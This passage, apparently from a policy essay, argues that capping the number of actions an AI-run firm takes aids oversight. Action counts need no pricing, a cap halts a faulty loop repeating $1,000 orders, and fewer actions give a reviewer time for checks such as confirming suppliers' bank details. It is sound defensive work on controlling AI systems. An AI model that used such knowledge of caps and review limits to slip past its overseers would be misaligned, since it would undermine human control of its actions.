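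A count also doesn't require anyone to put a value on each action. An AI-run firm sends emails, edits files and signs contracts, which have no common unit. Any unit the owner chooses may miss what matters. For example, token billing measures how much text a model reads and writes, but not how many records its code deletes. The cost limits in the executive orders depend on agencies' own estimates. At Citigroup, missing price data left the warning about the whole basket without a total, but the limits on message rates still worked because they needed no prices.

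Limiting the number of actions is also a good defence against runaway loops. If a fault makes the firm's program place the same $1,000 order ten times a second, a cap of 100 orders stops it after ten seconds, when it has spent $100,000. Without a cap, it would spend $36 million in an hour.

Finally, a reviewer can look more closely at each action when there are fewer. Someone with 500 minutes a day has 30 seconds for each of 1,000 orders, or five minutes for each of 100. If the firm has consolidated fully, the reviewer still has only 30 seconds per $1,000 of goods, so checking every item is no easier. But some checks take the same time for an order of any size. If confirming a supplier's bank details takes two minutes, the reviewer can't do it for all 1,000 orders, because that would take more than 33 hours. Doing it for 100 orders takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves three minutes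 per order to look at what the firm is buying.
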